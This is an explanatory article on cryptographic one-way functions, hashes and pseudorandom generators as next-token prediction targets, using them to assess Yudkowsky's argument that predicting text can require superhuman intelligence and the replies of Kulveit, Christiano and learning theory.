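# One-way functions and hashes as prediction targets: what training on unpredictable text can and cannot teach

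## Prediction, loss and one-way functions

Language models such as GPT and Claude are first trained to predict text. In this phase, the longest of their training, developers feed a model existing documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. Much ordinary writing is at least partly predictable, but some text is almost impossible to predict, such as an access key in a configuration file, the string that produced a hash, the winning number in a Bitcoin block, or the prime factors printed after their product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used such text to argue that predicting what people write can demand more intelligence than writing it did. Critics answered that tokens nobody can predict add the same constant to every model's loss and so teach a model nothing. Both sides use ideas from information theory and cryptography, and the dispute is hard to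 follow without them.

### Loss in bits

A predictor assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Its loss on a token, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 4 bits if it was 1/16, and 0 if it was 1. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

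A random 128-bit key written in hexadecimal has 32 characters, each equally likely to be any of the sixteen digits from 0 to f. The best forecast gives every digit a probability of 1/16, so it loses 4 bits per character and 128 bits over the whole key. Favoring any digit raises the average loss. For example, a predictor that puts 1/2 on "7" and spreads the rest evenly over the other fifteen digits loses only 1 bit when a 7 comes, but it loses 4.91 bits in the other fifteen cases out of sixteen, for an average of 4.66 bits per character.

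Shannon entropy is the lowest average loss that a predictor could achieve if it knew the true distribution and had unlimited computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the surprise of an outcome x as log 1/P(x) and entropy as the average surprise, the sum of P(x) · log2(1/P(x)) over all outcomes. The entropy of a piece of text depends on what came before it. If a configuration file repeats a key, the second copy has an entropy of zero, and a model that has learnt to copy predicts it with almost no loss.

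The lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on how much computation it has. Suppose a file prints the SHA-256 hash of a random 128-bit key and then the key itself. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any input into 256 bits. There are 2^128 keys and 2^256 possible hashes, so practically every key has a unique hash. The hash therefore determines the key, and the Shannon entropy of the key given its hash is almost zero. A predictor with unlimited computation could reach that loss by trying all 2^128 keys. No physical computer can do this, and as far as anyone knows, the loss on the key stays at about 128 bits for any predictor that runs on one. Finzi and colleagues use the term time-bounded entropy for the part of the data that stays unpredictable to the best model within a fixed computing limit. Cryptographers deliberately design functions that make time-bounded entropy much higher than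 Shannon entropy.

### One-way functions and what they leave in the open

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on random inputs. "Easy" means that some algorithm computes f(x) in a time bounded by a polynomial in n, the length of x in bits. To make "infeasible" precise, imagine that someone draws x uniformly from all n-bit strings and hands over only n and f(x). An algorithm A, itself limited to polynomial time but free to toss coins, must name an input that produces f(x). The function is one-way if, for every such A,

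Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) is negligible: as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. Any input that maps to f(x) counts as a win. Such an input is a preimage, and it need not be the x that the other party drew. The standard candidate is the multiplication of two large random primes, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers undoes efficiently.

The formula applies only to random inputs. However good the function is, an attacker can find a four-digit PIN from its hash by trying all ten thousand possibilities, and can find a dictionary word the same way.

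The definition of a one-way function can be restated in bits of loss. If an efficient predictor is shown f(x) and its total loss over the characters of x averages L bits, then sampling characters one at a time from its forecasts gives an inverter. The inverter recovers the original x with probability 2^(−loss), and since that curve is convex, its average success is at least 2^(−L). So a predictor that brought the average loss on a hashed 128-bit key down to 20 bits would produce the key, on average, at least once in about a million draws, and anyone could check each draw by hashing it. For a one-way function, L must therefore grow faster than any multiple of log n, where n is the length of x. This bound is much smaller than n, so a function can be one-way even if most of its input can be read from its output.

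A one-way function can reveal half of its input. Let g be one-way, and define f(a, b) = (a, g(b)), where a and b are the two halves of the input. Then f is also one-way, because anyone with a method for inverting f could invert g by putting a random a in front of g(b), running the method on the pair, and taking the second half of the answer. But f outputs a unchanged, so a predictor that sees f(a, b) and must then predict a and b can predict a with zero loss.

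Cryptographers can concentrate the difficulty of inverting a one-way function f in a single bit. A hard-core bit of f is a bit h(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. An efficient predictor therefore has a loss of one bit on h(x), to within a negligible amount. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that every one-way function has such a bit after a small modification. The modified function outputs f(x) together with a random string r of the same length as x, and the hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, those bits are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1.

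This bit must be hard to predict because an algorithm that always got the parity right could be used to find x. Its answers for r and for r with the i-th bit flipped would differ exactly when the i-th bit of x is 1, so n such pairs of answers, one for each bit, would give all of x. The difficult part of the proof extends this to an algorithm that is right only slightly more than half the time.

### From one hidden bit to pseudorandom text

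A pseudorandom generator is a program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer output of n bits that no efficient test can tell from random bits. Finzi and colleagues state the condition as a gap between two probabilities. For every efficient test D that answers 0 or 1,

| Pr[ D(G(s)) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(u) = 1 ] | < ε(k),

with s a random seed, u a truly random n-bit string and ε negligible again. Shannon entropy and practical loss come apart here about as far as they can. A million bits grown from a 128-bit seed have an entropy of at most 128 bits, because the seed determines everything. If the generator is sound, an efficient predictor without the seed still loses about a million.

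That last step, from tests to prediction, rests on a theorem that Andrew Yao published in 1982. A generator passes all efficient tests if and only if no efficient algorithm, given the output so far, can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. One direction is easy to see, because a successful next-bit guesser can be turned into a test by running it along the string and counting its correct guesses.

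For the converse, suppose a test D distinguishes the generator's n-bit output from random bits with a gap of δ. We can form a sequence of hybrid strings in which the i-th string takes its first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. The sequence goes from entirely random to entirely generated in n steps, so D must distinguish some pair of neighbours with a gap of at least δ/n. Those neighbours differ only in the source of one bit, and D's response to that bit gives a way to predict it from the earlier bits with an advantage of at least δ/n. A language model does the same kind of prediction with tokens instead of bits, so Yao's equivalence applies to it as to any other efficient algorithm.

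Hard-core bits can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. If the one-way function f is a permutation, meaning that it maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, the generator starts from a secret x, applies f repeatedly, and outputs one hard-core bit each time. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali had this idea in the early 1980s. With far more work, Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby later showed that a generator can be built from any one-way function.

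A pseudorandom function is a keyed function F(k, x) that no efficient test can distinguish from a random function without the key, even if the test can choose inputs x and see the outputs. Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Micali built one from a pseudorandom generator whose output is twice as long as its input. Their construction places the key at the root of a binary tree. At each node above the leaves, the generator runs on that node's value, and the left half of the output goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. The bits of x determine the path from the root to a leaf, and the value at that leaf is F(k, x). A tree of depth 128 has 2^128 leaves, but computing any one of them takes 128 runs of the generator.

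The implications also hold in reverse. Concatenating F(k, 1), F(k, 2) and so on gives a pseudorandom generator. A generator whose output is sufficiently longer than its seed is itself a one-way function, because an algorithm that recovered seeds could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, nearly all of which have no seed. So if one-way functions, pseudorandom generators or pseudorandom functions exist, all three do.

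### What nobody has proved

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose yes-answers it can check in polynomial time, given a solution. If P equalled NP, no function could be one-way. To invert f at y = f(x), where x has n bits, an algorithm can first ask whether some n-bit preimage of y begins with 0. This is an NP question because a preimage is easy to check, so if P = NP, the algorithm could answer it quickly. It could then fix the first bit, ask about the second, and have a whole preimage after n questions. Proving that one-way functions exist would therefore prove that P differs from NP, which would settle the best-known open problem in computer science.

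P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. It means only that every fast algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, which may be rare and contrived, whereas every fast algorithm must fail to invert a one-way function on nearly all random inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, makes the same distinction between worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP and stronger average-case assumptions, which he calls cryptographic. Among cryptographic assumptions, though, the existence of one-way functions is a mild one. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, assume only this to show that certain step-by-step computations are hard to learn from their final answers alone; earlier work had assumed more.

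Everything above about loss assumes that one-way functions exist. Researchers believe they do because decades of attacks on candidate functions have failed.

### How well the hash functions hold up

The only evidence that the functions found in real text are secure is the record of attacks on them. A cryptographic hash function compresses an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and inverting it or finding two inputs with the same digest should be infeasible. MD5 produces a 128-bit digest and SHA-256 a 256-bit one. Each is a single fixed function with no n that could grow, so the asymptotic definition does not strictly apply, and cryptographers instead measure strength by the fewest evaluations of the function that any known attack needs.

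An attacker might want a collision or a preimage. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision as two distinct messages with the same digest, and a preimage attack as getting from a digest back to an input. For an n-bit digest, trying inputs blindly finds a preimage after about 2^n evaluations but a collision after only about 2^(n/2), because that many digests already form on the order of 2^n pairs. Only preimages bear on prediction, because someone who finds a collision has chosen both messages, which doesn't help with a digest that somebody else has printed.

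Collisions in MD5 are far easier to find than preimages. Finding a collision takes about two million evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The first preimage attack on the full function took 2^123.4 evaluations, about 24 times fewer than blind trial but still infeasible. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier preimage attacks, but no practical one is public. MD5 is broken in the sense that collisions are easy to find, which is almost no evidence that a random key can be recovered from its MD5 hash.

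SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer. Guo and colleagues extended the attacks from 45 steps to 46 and 47, in what they describe as the first theoretical progress against the SHA-2 family in a decade. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) lists the work required at 47 steps as 2^255.6, compared with 2^256 for blind trial. The attack saves about a quarter of the work but is still infeasible.

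Collision attacks have advanced faster here too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, extended practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. Days later, an overlapping team, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, estimated the complexity of a 38-step collision at 2^104.3 and that of a 36-step collision at 2^58.1, which is within reach of a large computation.

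The preimages computed so far cover far fewer steps. Wain's program finds a 19-step preimage for a prescribed digest in a median of 19.5 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation. At 20 steps the work rises to 2^46.6 evaluations, or 191 hours on a ten-core desktop chip. In this construction, each of the 44 remaining steps adds another 32-bit condition, which multiplies the work by roughly four billion unless someone finds new degrees of freedom in the algebra.

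An AI system appears to have done most of that work. Wain reports that a month of exploration with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 Max was unproductive, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon then discovered the algebraic shortcuts, wrote the solvers and drafted the manuscript. Only Wain's testimony supports this division of credit, and the reviews Wain reports came from other AI models. However, anyone can check the preimages by running the 46 published messages through the shortened function. Wain also builds on methods of K. S. Basra, whose manuscripts acknowledge substantial help from AI tools.

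AI agents have also made progress against other hash functions. Liu and colleagues report thirteen practical results on reduced versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, and on hashing built from the AES cipher. The main result is a collision on six-round Keccak, a public challenge open since 2011. The agents had abandoned the route as blocked until a researcher told the model that someone had already solved it, although no public solution existed. Full SHA-3 has 24 rounds, and the team claims no weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) concerns a signature scheme and reduced-round AES, neither of which is a hash function. None of these AI results is an attack on full MD5 or on all 64 steps of SHA-256.

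### Planted and searched answers

For every kind of unpredictable text, it matters whether an answer was planted, meaning that the writer chose the answer first and computed the puzzle from it. One of Wain's targets, the digest ba7816bf…, is a standard test value, the full 64-step SHA-256 hash of the string "abc". Whoever first wrote the digest down started from "abc" and hashed it, which took one evaluation. A document that prints the digest and then "abc" therefore contains a planted answer.

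Wain started with the target digest, ba7816bf…, and used a program to try candidates until it found a 55-byte message, beginning edf6e70a in hexadecimal, that yields this digest after 20 steps. The message is a searched answer: nobody knew it beforehand, and finding it took days of computing.

A planted answer can be arbitrarily harder to predict than it was to write, because the writer didn't have to solve the problem. When the writer searched for the answer, the effort of that search limits how hard it is to find one, because a predictor with the same method and the same amount of computation could also find an answer, though possibly a different one. A 55-byte message has 440 bits and the digest only 256, so each digest has about 2^184 preimages of that length. If the writer had planted a random 55-byte message, even a predictor with unlimited computation would lose about 184 bits on it.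 Wain's program searches a much narrower family, which by the program's estimate holds some 1,550 solutions per target at 20 steps. A predictor that knew the method and could run it to the end would need fewer than 11 bits to identify which solution the program printed, and none if it also knew the order in which the program tried its candidates.

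## Lists of hashes and prime factors: the argument and its first replies

In April 2023 Yudkowsky posted *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong to answer a common argument that language models can't end up smarter than the people whose writing they are trained to imitate. One reader of the post had heard skilled Google engineers argue that the internet is human-level intelligence, so even a huge network trained on it has to stop at that level. They conceded when the reader told them about the hash example.

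### The two lists

Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He thinks this task can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text has, and he offers two lists as evidence. Each entry in the first list gives the product of two primes, then the primes. Each entry in the second gives a hash, then the plaintext (the string that was hashed).

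The writer of either list starts with the answers, so writing an entry takes only one multiplication or one hash evaluation. But predicting the entry from left to right means factoring the product or inverting the hash. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to do this, and says it obviously won't for primes of any significant size. He uses the lists only to show that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it.

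When a random 128-bit key follows its SHA-256 hash, a predictor with unlimited computation loses about 128 bits on the hash and about 0 on the key. It loses only 128 on the hash because only about 2^128 of the 2^256 256-bit values can occur. A predictor that runs on a physical computer can't tell which values can occur, so it loses 256 bits on the hash and about 128 more on the key. Its total is about 384 bits for an entry containing 128 bits of randomness. The extra 256 bits come entirely from limited computation, and no human could avoid any of that loss either.

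### The earlier, shorter version

Yudkowsky had already given the hash example in a comment on another LessWrong post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, which makes a milder case for superhuman models. At a fair in 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Random errors cancel in a crowd, so a model trained on many writers can do better than a typical writer, but by this argument it can't do better than the crowd's combined judgment.

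Yudkowsky wrote in his comment, "Arbitrarily good prediction of human-generated text can demand arbitrarily high superhuman intelligence." His first demonstration was a list in which each hash came before its plaintext. In the second, he imagined training a model only on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and then asking it to write papers for titles dated 2020.

The hash list is a better demonstration than the 2020 paper. A commenter pointed out that nobody could derive the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria from papers written before its discovery, so part of the loss on a 2020 paper is Shannon entropy, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Another commenter doubted that the model would produce a real 2020 paper, since it might write fiction that could have appeared in 2010. Neither objection applies to a hash followed by a long random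 key, where the predictor lacks only computation.

When a reader called the demonstrations over-simplified conjectures, Yudkowsky answered that they were folk theorems, the mathematicians' term for results that specialists treat as known without a published proof. In principle, he wrote, applying more intelligence can keep lowering the loss on human text, well past the level of intelligence that the energy in the reachable universe could support. Any limit on how intelligent the model becomes must then come from the training procedure rather than the loss. He did not say there how tight the limits of training might be, which was the subject of most of the later criticism.

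### Why a GAN can choose the plaintext first

To show what is special about prediction, Yudkowsky compares GPTs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data, each trained against the other. A generator that has to produce convincing entries for the hash list can pick a plaintext, hash it, and print the hash in front. Even a discriminator that had learnt to compute hashes would find nothing wrong. The generator never has to invert a hash, whereas a predictor has to work from one that somebody else chose. One commenter drew the same contrast with coins, saying that simulating a coin that lands heads half the time is much easier than predicting how a real one will land.

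The comparison holds only if the generator writes without a given text to continue. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, pointed out that a conditional GAN has an even harder task than a next-token predictor, because it has to continue a given text so that the result passes for human. If the given text is a real hash, the generator must find a preimage to get past a discriminator that can compute hashes. A predictor in the same position can give every character an equal probability and incur a fixed loss.

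A language model could in principle use the GAN's trick when it writes entries of its own. It would choose a phrase internally, hash it, and print the hash followed by the phrase. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that training would remove this ability even from a model that began with it, because the hashes in training text always come from somebody else's plaintext. If the model has chosen its own phrase and assigns 99% probability to the first hexadecimal digit of that phrase's hash, its average loss on the digit will be 9.9 bits. Assigning equal probability to all 16 digits gives a loss of only 4 bits, so training favours that. A model trained this way prints a meaningless string of hash characters and then an unrelated phrase.

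Another commenter objected that the model might be able to guess the plaintext in advance. Raising the probability of the correct hash from 10^−20 to 10^−10 would still halve the loss on the hash, from 66 bits to 33, and a model might learn the method on predictable phrases and then extend it to others. The first commenter replied that training selects strongly against any policy with such a low success rate. Guessing each character at its base rate, which is 1/64 if the hash is in base-64 notation, does better.

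Which of them is right depends on how many of the likely plaintexts the model can hash. Suppose the plaintext is one of ten billion equally likely phrases. A predictor that hashed them all in advance would give the correct digest a probability of 10^−10, for a loss of 33 bits instead of 256. If it could hash only a thousand, it could put a total probability of one in ten million on those digests and spread the rest evenly, which would lower the expected loss by about 0.00002 bits per entry. So a hedged guess lowers the loss a little, as the second commenter said, but far too little to shape a model unless the model can hash a good share of the candidates, and it can hash practically none of them when the plaintext is a random 128-bit key.

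The second commenter ended with the narrower claim that left-to-right prediction is at a disadvantage whenever the next item is hard to compute from the previous one but the reverse is easy. Neither of them disputed that.

### From hard text to "harder than being an actual human"

Yudkowsky then moves from the lists to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody was smart enough to foresee. People also spend hours or days on text that GPT-4 must predict word by word, in about 200 sequential steps per word by Yudkowsky's rough guess. Even human mistakes take skill to predict, because the predictor has to work out which error a person will make. A predictor playing that person, like an actress, would reproduce the errors without being equally error-prone itself.

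Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who, when asked to make up random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be only 2.3 bits, compared with 20 bits for a predictor that gave the word one chance in a million. Predicting the word this well requires a very hard inference about who is talking and what they are thinking, even though the speaker made it up with no effort.

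Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Because the task is both harder than being a human and different from it, he argues, it would be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do. He therefore considers them predictors, not imitators or simulators. "Simulators" refers to an essay by janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had described GPT as a system that simulates whatever process might have produced a text.

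The comparison between predicting text and being a human is weaker than the point about the lists. If hash functions are hard to invert, then a hashed key is harder to predict than to write. But whether one whole task is harder than another depends on how well each must be done, which was one of Jan Kulveit's objections.

### Kulveit's objection: minds with limited resources

Kulveit, also an AI alignment researcher, agreed that predicting the internet doesn't cap a model at human level, but thought the argument for it was confused. He argued that human brains also work to reduce prediction error, on sensory input, and that the unlimited version of this task is about as hard as predicting all text. A friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required the friend's brain to have a predictive model of the combined results of a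 very large number of particle collisions. Humans and GPTs therefore differ in their data, architecture and resources, but the task is equally open-ended for both. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that on the level at which an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

Kulveit's main point was about what he called cognitive economy. Any real mind has limited computation and must decide where to use it. If a text begins by announcing a list of random numbers, a smart but limited predictor would use very little computation on the individual numbers, especially if working back to the process that generated them would take a lot. He treated human errors the same way. Systematic errors may be worth predicting, and often the simplest way is to emulate the process behind them.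 Random errors are more like lottery numbers. A mind that could give "mongo" a 20% probability would need so much data and spare computation that Kulveit placed it in the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods".

He used the lottery to argue more generally that someone who knows which behaviour would minimise a model's loss still knows very little about what the model will learn. Some people try to predict the winning numbers because they would gain so much by succeeding, but an observer can infer almost nothing from this about what they can do. The hash list is a good example, because a model with a fixed amount of computation per token does better if it identifies a string as a hash, spreads its probability evenly, and uses the rest of its capacity on text where more computation improves its predictions.

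Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task, and hadn't compared that task with every possible description of what a brain does. Kulveit called this comparison a type error because it compares a task, which can always be done better, with a particular level of performance. Predicting the activity of the retina perfectly is as hard as predicting text perfectly. Predicting it well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but the standards are too different for this to be informative. With realistic standards for both, neither task is clearly harder, since GPT-4 predicts text better than humans but can't do what they do. Kulveit added that a phone can easily remember a random number of fifty thousand digits, which no human can, and that this implies very little about either. The same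 could be said of a program that inverted hashes by trying every key, which would beat every human at the hash list but might be unable to do anything else.

Yudkowsky then explained that his post was answering people who say that a model trained to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. He agreed with Kulveit that GPT's task isn't harder in principle than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he had never claimed otherwise. Kulveit replied that he agreed the imitation argument is wrong, but thought parts of the post were not valid reasons for rejecting it.

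Yudkowsky didn't need to compare the difficulty of predicting text with that of being a human. His opponents claimed that predicting human text never requires more than human ability, and one list of hashes is enough to refute that.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano also accepted much of the post. He expected GPTs to think in ways very unlike humans and to become much smarter than humans in the limit. He doubted whether the difficulty of the training task means much for models nowhere near that limit. A model can keep improving at predicting text more or less indefinitely, and he thought that matching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

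Another commenter asked why difficulty should stop being meaningful just because a model is far from perfect. Christiano answered with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on factoring being hard. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a policy trained on this game wins 33% of the time, that difficulty isn't interesting. In any sense that matters for judging this policy, the game is easier than the theorem.

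The game also becomes a prediction target if a text prints each encrypted move and then the move itself. If the opponent picks moves at random, a predictor that can't break the cipher gives each possible move a probability of 1/3 and loses log2(3), or 1.585 bits, per move. A predictor with unlimited computation loses nothing. So predicting the moves can be as hard as breaking RSA, yet success saves less than two bits per move. A low score doesn't show whether the predictor is a trivial program or a very capable one that still can't break the cipher.

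The game as Christiano stated it has a technical flaw. RSA is a public-key cipher, so anyone can encrypt with it. In its plain form, it turns a message m into m^e mod N, where e and N are public. If e = 3 and N = 33, and 2, 3 and 4 stand for rock, paper and scissors, the three moves encrypt to 8, 27 and 31. A player who sees 27 then knows that the opponent chose paper. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a player can still encrypt all three moves and compare the results with what the opponent sent, without factoring N. A hashed four-digit PIN is weak for the same reason, since anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and compare.

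Real systems prevent this by adding random padding to a message before encrypting it. Each move then has a huge number of possible ciphertexts, so encrypting "paper" again almost certainly gives a different one. With this padding, Christiano's example works as he intended.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people write or by predicting it, a question the loss alone doesn't settle. For example, one could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict how a person would reason step by step about that outcome. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, the model is relying on reasoning steps it copied from people. A model of unlimited ability would hardly need those steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so for him the question remained empirical.

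### No ceiling, but no slope either

LessWrong users returned to the argument when they reviewed the forum's 2023 posts. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, since developers were by then also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. Another defended the post by reading it as a claim about gradients, the directions in which small changes to a model lower its loss. On this reading, a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by becoming more capable, and Yudkowsky's examples make this obvious. Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading, that GPT's task is harder than matching human performance at it. The commenter who proposed that reading noted that the same is true of almost any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi.

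The hash list supports the claim that the loss has no ceiling at human level, but not the claim that training will carry a model past that level. Training can do that only if changes within its reach lower the loss noticeably, and predicting a random key from its hash offers no such changes. A predictor that could test 2^60 keys (about a billion billion) before each forecast would find the right key about once in 2^68 forecasts, which would lower its average loss on the key by less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit. No known partial attack on full SHA-256 does noticeably better, and for some cryptographic targets there are proofs that training cannot succeed.

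Two commenters argued over whether training on a hard task must make a system smarter. One pointed out that when GPT fails to predict something, training modifies it into something that might do better next time, whereas nobody performs brain surgery on a human after each bad prediction. The other replied that brains also adjust themselves when they fail to predict what they see, and asked readers to prove that P ≠ NP in the next five minutes for a million dollars. Readers who tried would have been no smarter afterwards, despite the hard task and large reward. Similarly, training changes a language model each time it fails to predict the hash list, but no small change brings it closer to inverting the hash.

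If prediction pushes models past human ability, it must happen on text where partial skill already lowers the loss. A reply to Yudkowsky's shorter version of the argument suggested more realistic candidates. A model can learn to recognise more types of writer than any person knows, pick up statistical regularities that nobody has noticed, and produce in one pass the kind of text that people get right only through revision and collaboration. A model can get better at each of these gradually, and each improvement lowers the loss a little.

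One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human, perhaps like Magnus Carlsen on his best day, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a chess engine built to win. Another replied that texts often give the outcome before the details. If the training games state the winner before the moves, they said, a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level when prompted with "White wins".

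That answer overstates what the prompt would do. Suppose human players in some position choose move A 60% of the time and B 40%, and White goes on to win half the games after A and 60% of those after B. Among the games White won, players chose A in 56% and B in 44%. A perfect predictor would reproduce those figures, so it would play only slightly better than the humans it learnt from. To get the figures right in every position, however, it would have to judge how each move changes White's chances, possibly better than any of the players could. Here, a small improvement in judgment does lower the loss.

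## Cryptographic output: what training can and cannot extract

Critics of the hash list replied, in effect, that no change training could make to a model would lower its loss on cryptographic text. For the output of a secure generator or keyed function, this claim follows from the definitions of security, which cover every efficient algorithm, including a training run.

### A learner would be an attack

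Suppose a text lists random 128-bit inputs x, each followed by one bit, F(k, x), where F is a pseudorandom function and the secret key k is the same on every line. A learner studies many lines and must then predict the bit for an unseen input. Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984, in the paper that founded the theory of efficient learning, that a successful learner would break the function.

The attack uses the learner to test whether an unknown function is F with a random key or a truly random function. The attacker draws random inputs, queries the function for their bits, and gives the pairs to the learner as training examples. She then draws one more input, compares the learner's prediction with the true bit, and answers "F" if they match.

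If the function is F, the prediction matches the actual bit with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is the learner's advantage over guessing. If the function is truly random, the bit at a new input is a fair coin toss independent of the examples, so the prediction is right half the time. The exception is when the last input already appeared among the examples, which has a probability of about 2^−88 after a trillion examples. The attacker therefore distinguishes F from a random function with a gap of almost exactly δ, and by definition every such gap must be negligible for a pseudorandom function. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) proves this even for learners that beat guessing only slightly, and only on average over the keys.

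The theorem rules out even a tiny reduction in loss. A predictor that is right 51% of the time on a random-looking bit can lower its loss from 1 bit to 0.9997, but no efficient learner can do this if F is secure.

The learner has enough data but too little computation. Each line rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a little over 128 lines usually determine the key, and a learner with unlimited computation could then predict every later bit with zero loss. Servedio cites a proof by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that, if factoring is hard, circuits of majority-vote gates only five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions. These circuits closely resemble small neural networks, so weights that would bring the loss to zero exist, but no efficient training procedure can find them.

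The attacker needed the function's values only at random inputs, so the argument also applies to weak pseudorandom functions, which need to be secure only against an adversary who cannot choose the inputs. A language model cannot choose them either, since it reads examples that other people wrote. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, notes that weak pseudorandom functions are enough for important uses such as symmetric-key encryption.

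Michael Kearns and Valiant later derived a similar result from public-key ciphers, and their argument fits Yudkowsky's lists more closely. Encryption needs only the public key, so an eavesdropper can encrypt any number of plaintexts of their choice and write a file that gives each ciphertext followed by its plaintext. If a learner trained on this file could learn to decrypt, the eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.

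The same reasoning applies to the hash list, because an attacker who can run SHA-256 can produce as many entries as they like. If training on the list yielded a model that inverted hashes, then generating the list, training the model and running it would together be an efficient way to invert the function. The definition of a one-way function rules this out, whatever the network's architecture or training method.

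Kearns and Valiant also found that showing a model most of the steps of a decryption need not help it. Servedio's example is RSA with exponent 3, and a toy version uses N = 5 × 11 = 55. The plaintext 7 encrypts to 7³ mod 55 = 13, and raising 13 to the power 27 modulo 55 decrypts it. Only someone who knows the factors 5 and 11 can easily compute the exponent 27. Suppose each line of the text contains the ciphertext and its successive squares modulo 55, which here are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the plaintext is the product of 31, 36, 4 and 13 modulo 55, which is 7.

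The only secret left is which of the five numbers to multiply, and the choice is the same on every line. With a real key, the plaintext is still as hard to predict, because anyone with the ciphertext could have computed the squares. Kearns and Valiant used this trick to show that even quite simple circuits can be infeasible to learn.

### If one-way functions did not exist

Cryptography is thus enough to make text unpredictable. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that it is also necessary, in a certain average sense. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can perform what they called universal extrapolation, predicting the output of any efficient random process nearly as well as the true distribution allows.

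The simplest case is a predictor that knows the process generating the text. The process turns random coin tosses into text, so the first part of the text is an easily computable function of the tosses. If no function is one-way, the predictor can work backwards from the part it has seen to coin tosses that would have produced it. Impagliazzo and Luby proved that it can then also sample almost evenly from all the coin tosses that fit. It predicts what comes next by rerunning the process with the sampled tosses. For example, given the first thousand bits from a pseudorandom generator, it would find the seed and continue the sequence.

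When the process is unknown, the predictor models it as a random program run for a limited number of steps. A process whose program is s bits long has a probability of roughly 2^−s. An ideal predictor that averages over all these programs therefore loses only on the order of s bits more, over the whole text, than one given the process from the start. If a generator's code takes 5,000 bits and its seed takes 128, the ideal predictor would lose a few thousand bits near the start of a million-bit output and almost nothing afterwards.

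Making this efficient for unknown processes is harder. The original method's running time grows exponentially with the text's computational depth, which is roughly the number of bits by which its shortest description shrinks when the program that prints it has no time limit. Goldberg and colleagues describe a newer method that treats the distant past as background data and conditions only on a short recent stretch, where the depth is usually small. It runs in polynomial time and predicts well at most positions, but it assumes that an efficient algorithm can estimate how far any string can be compressed under a time limit. As far as anyone knows, this is a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions.

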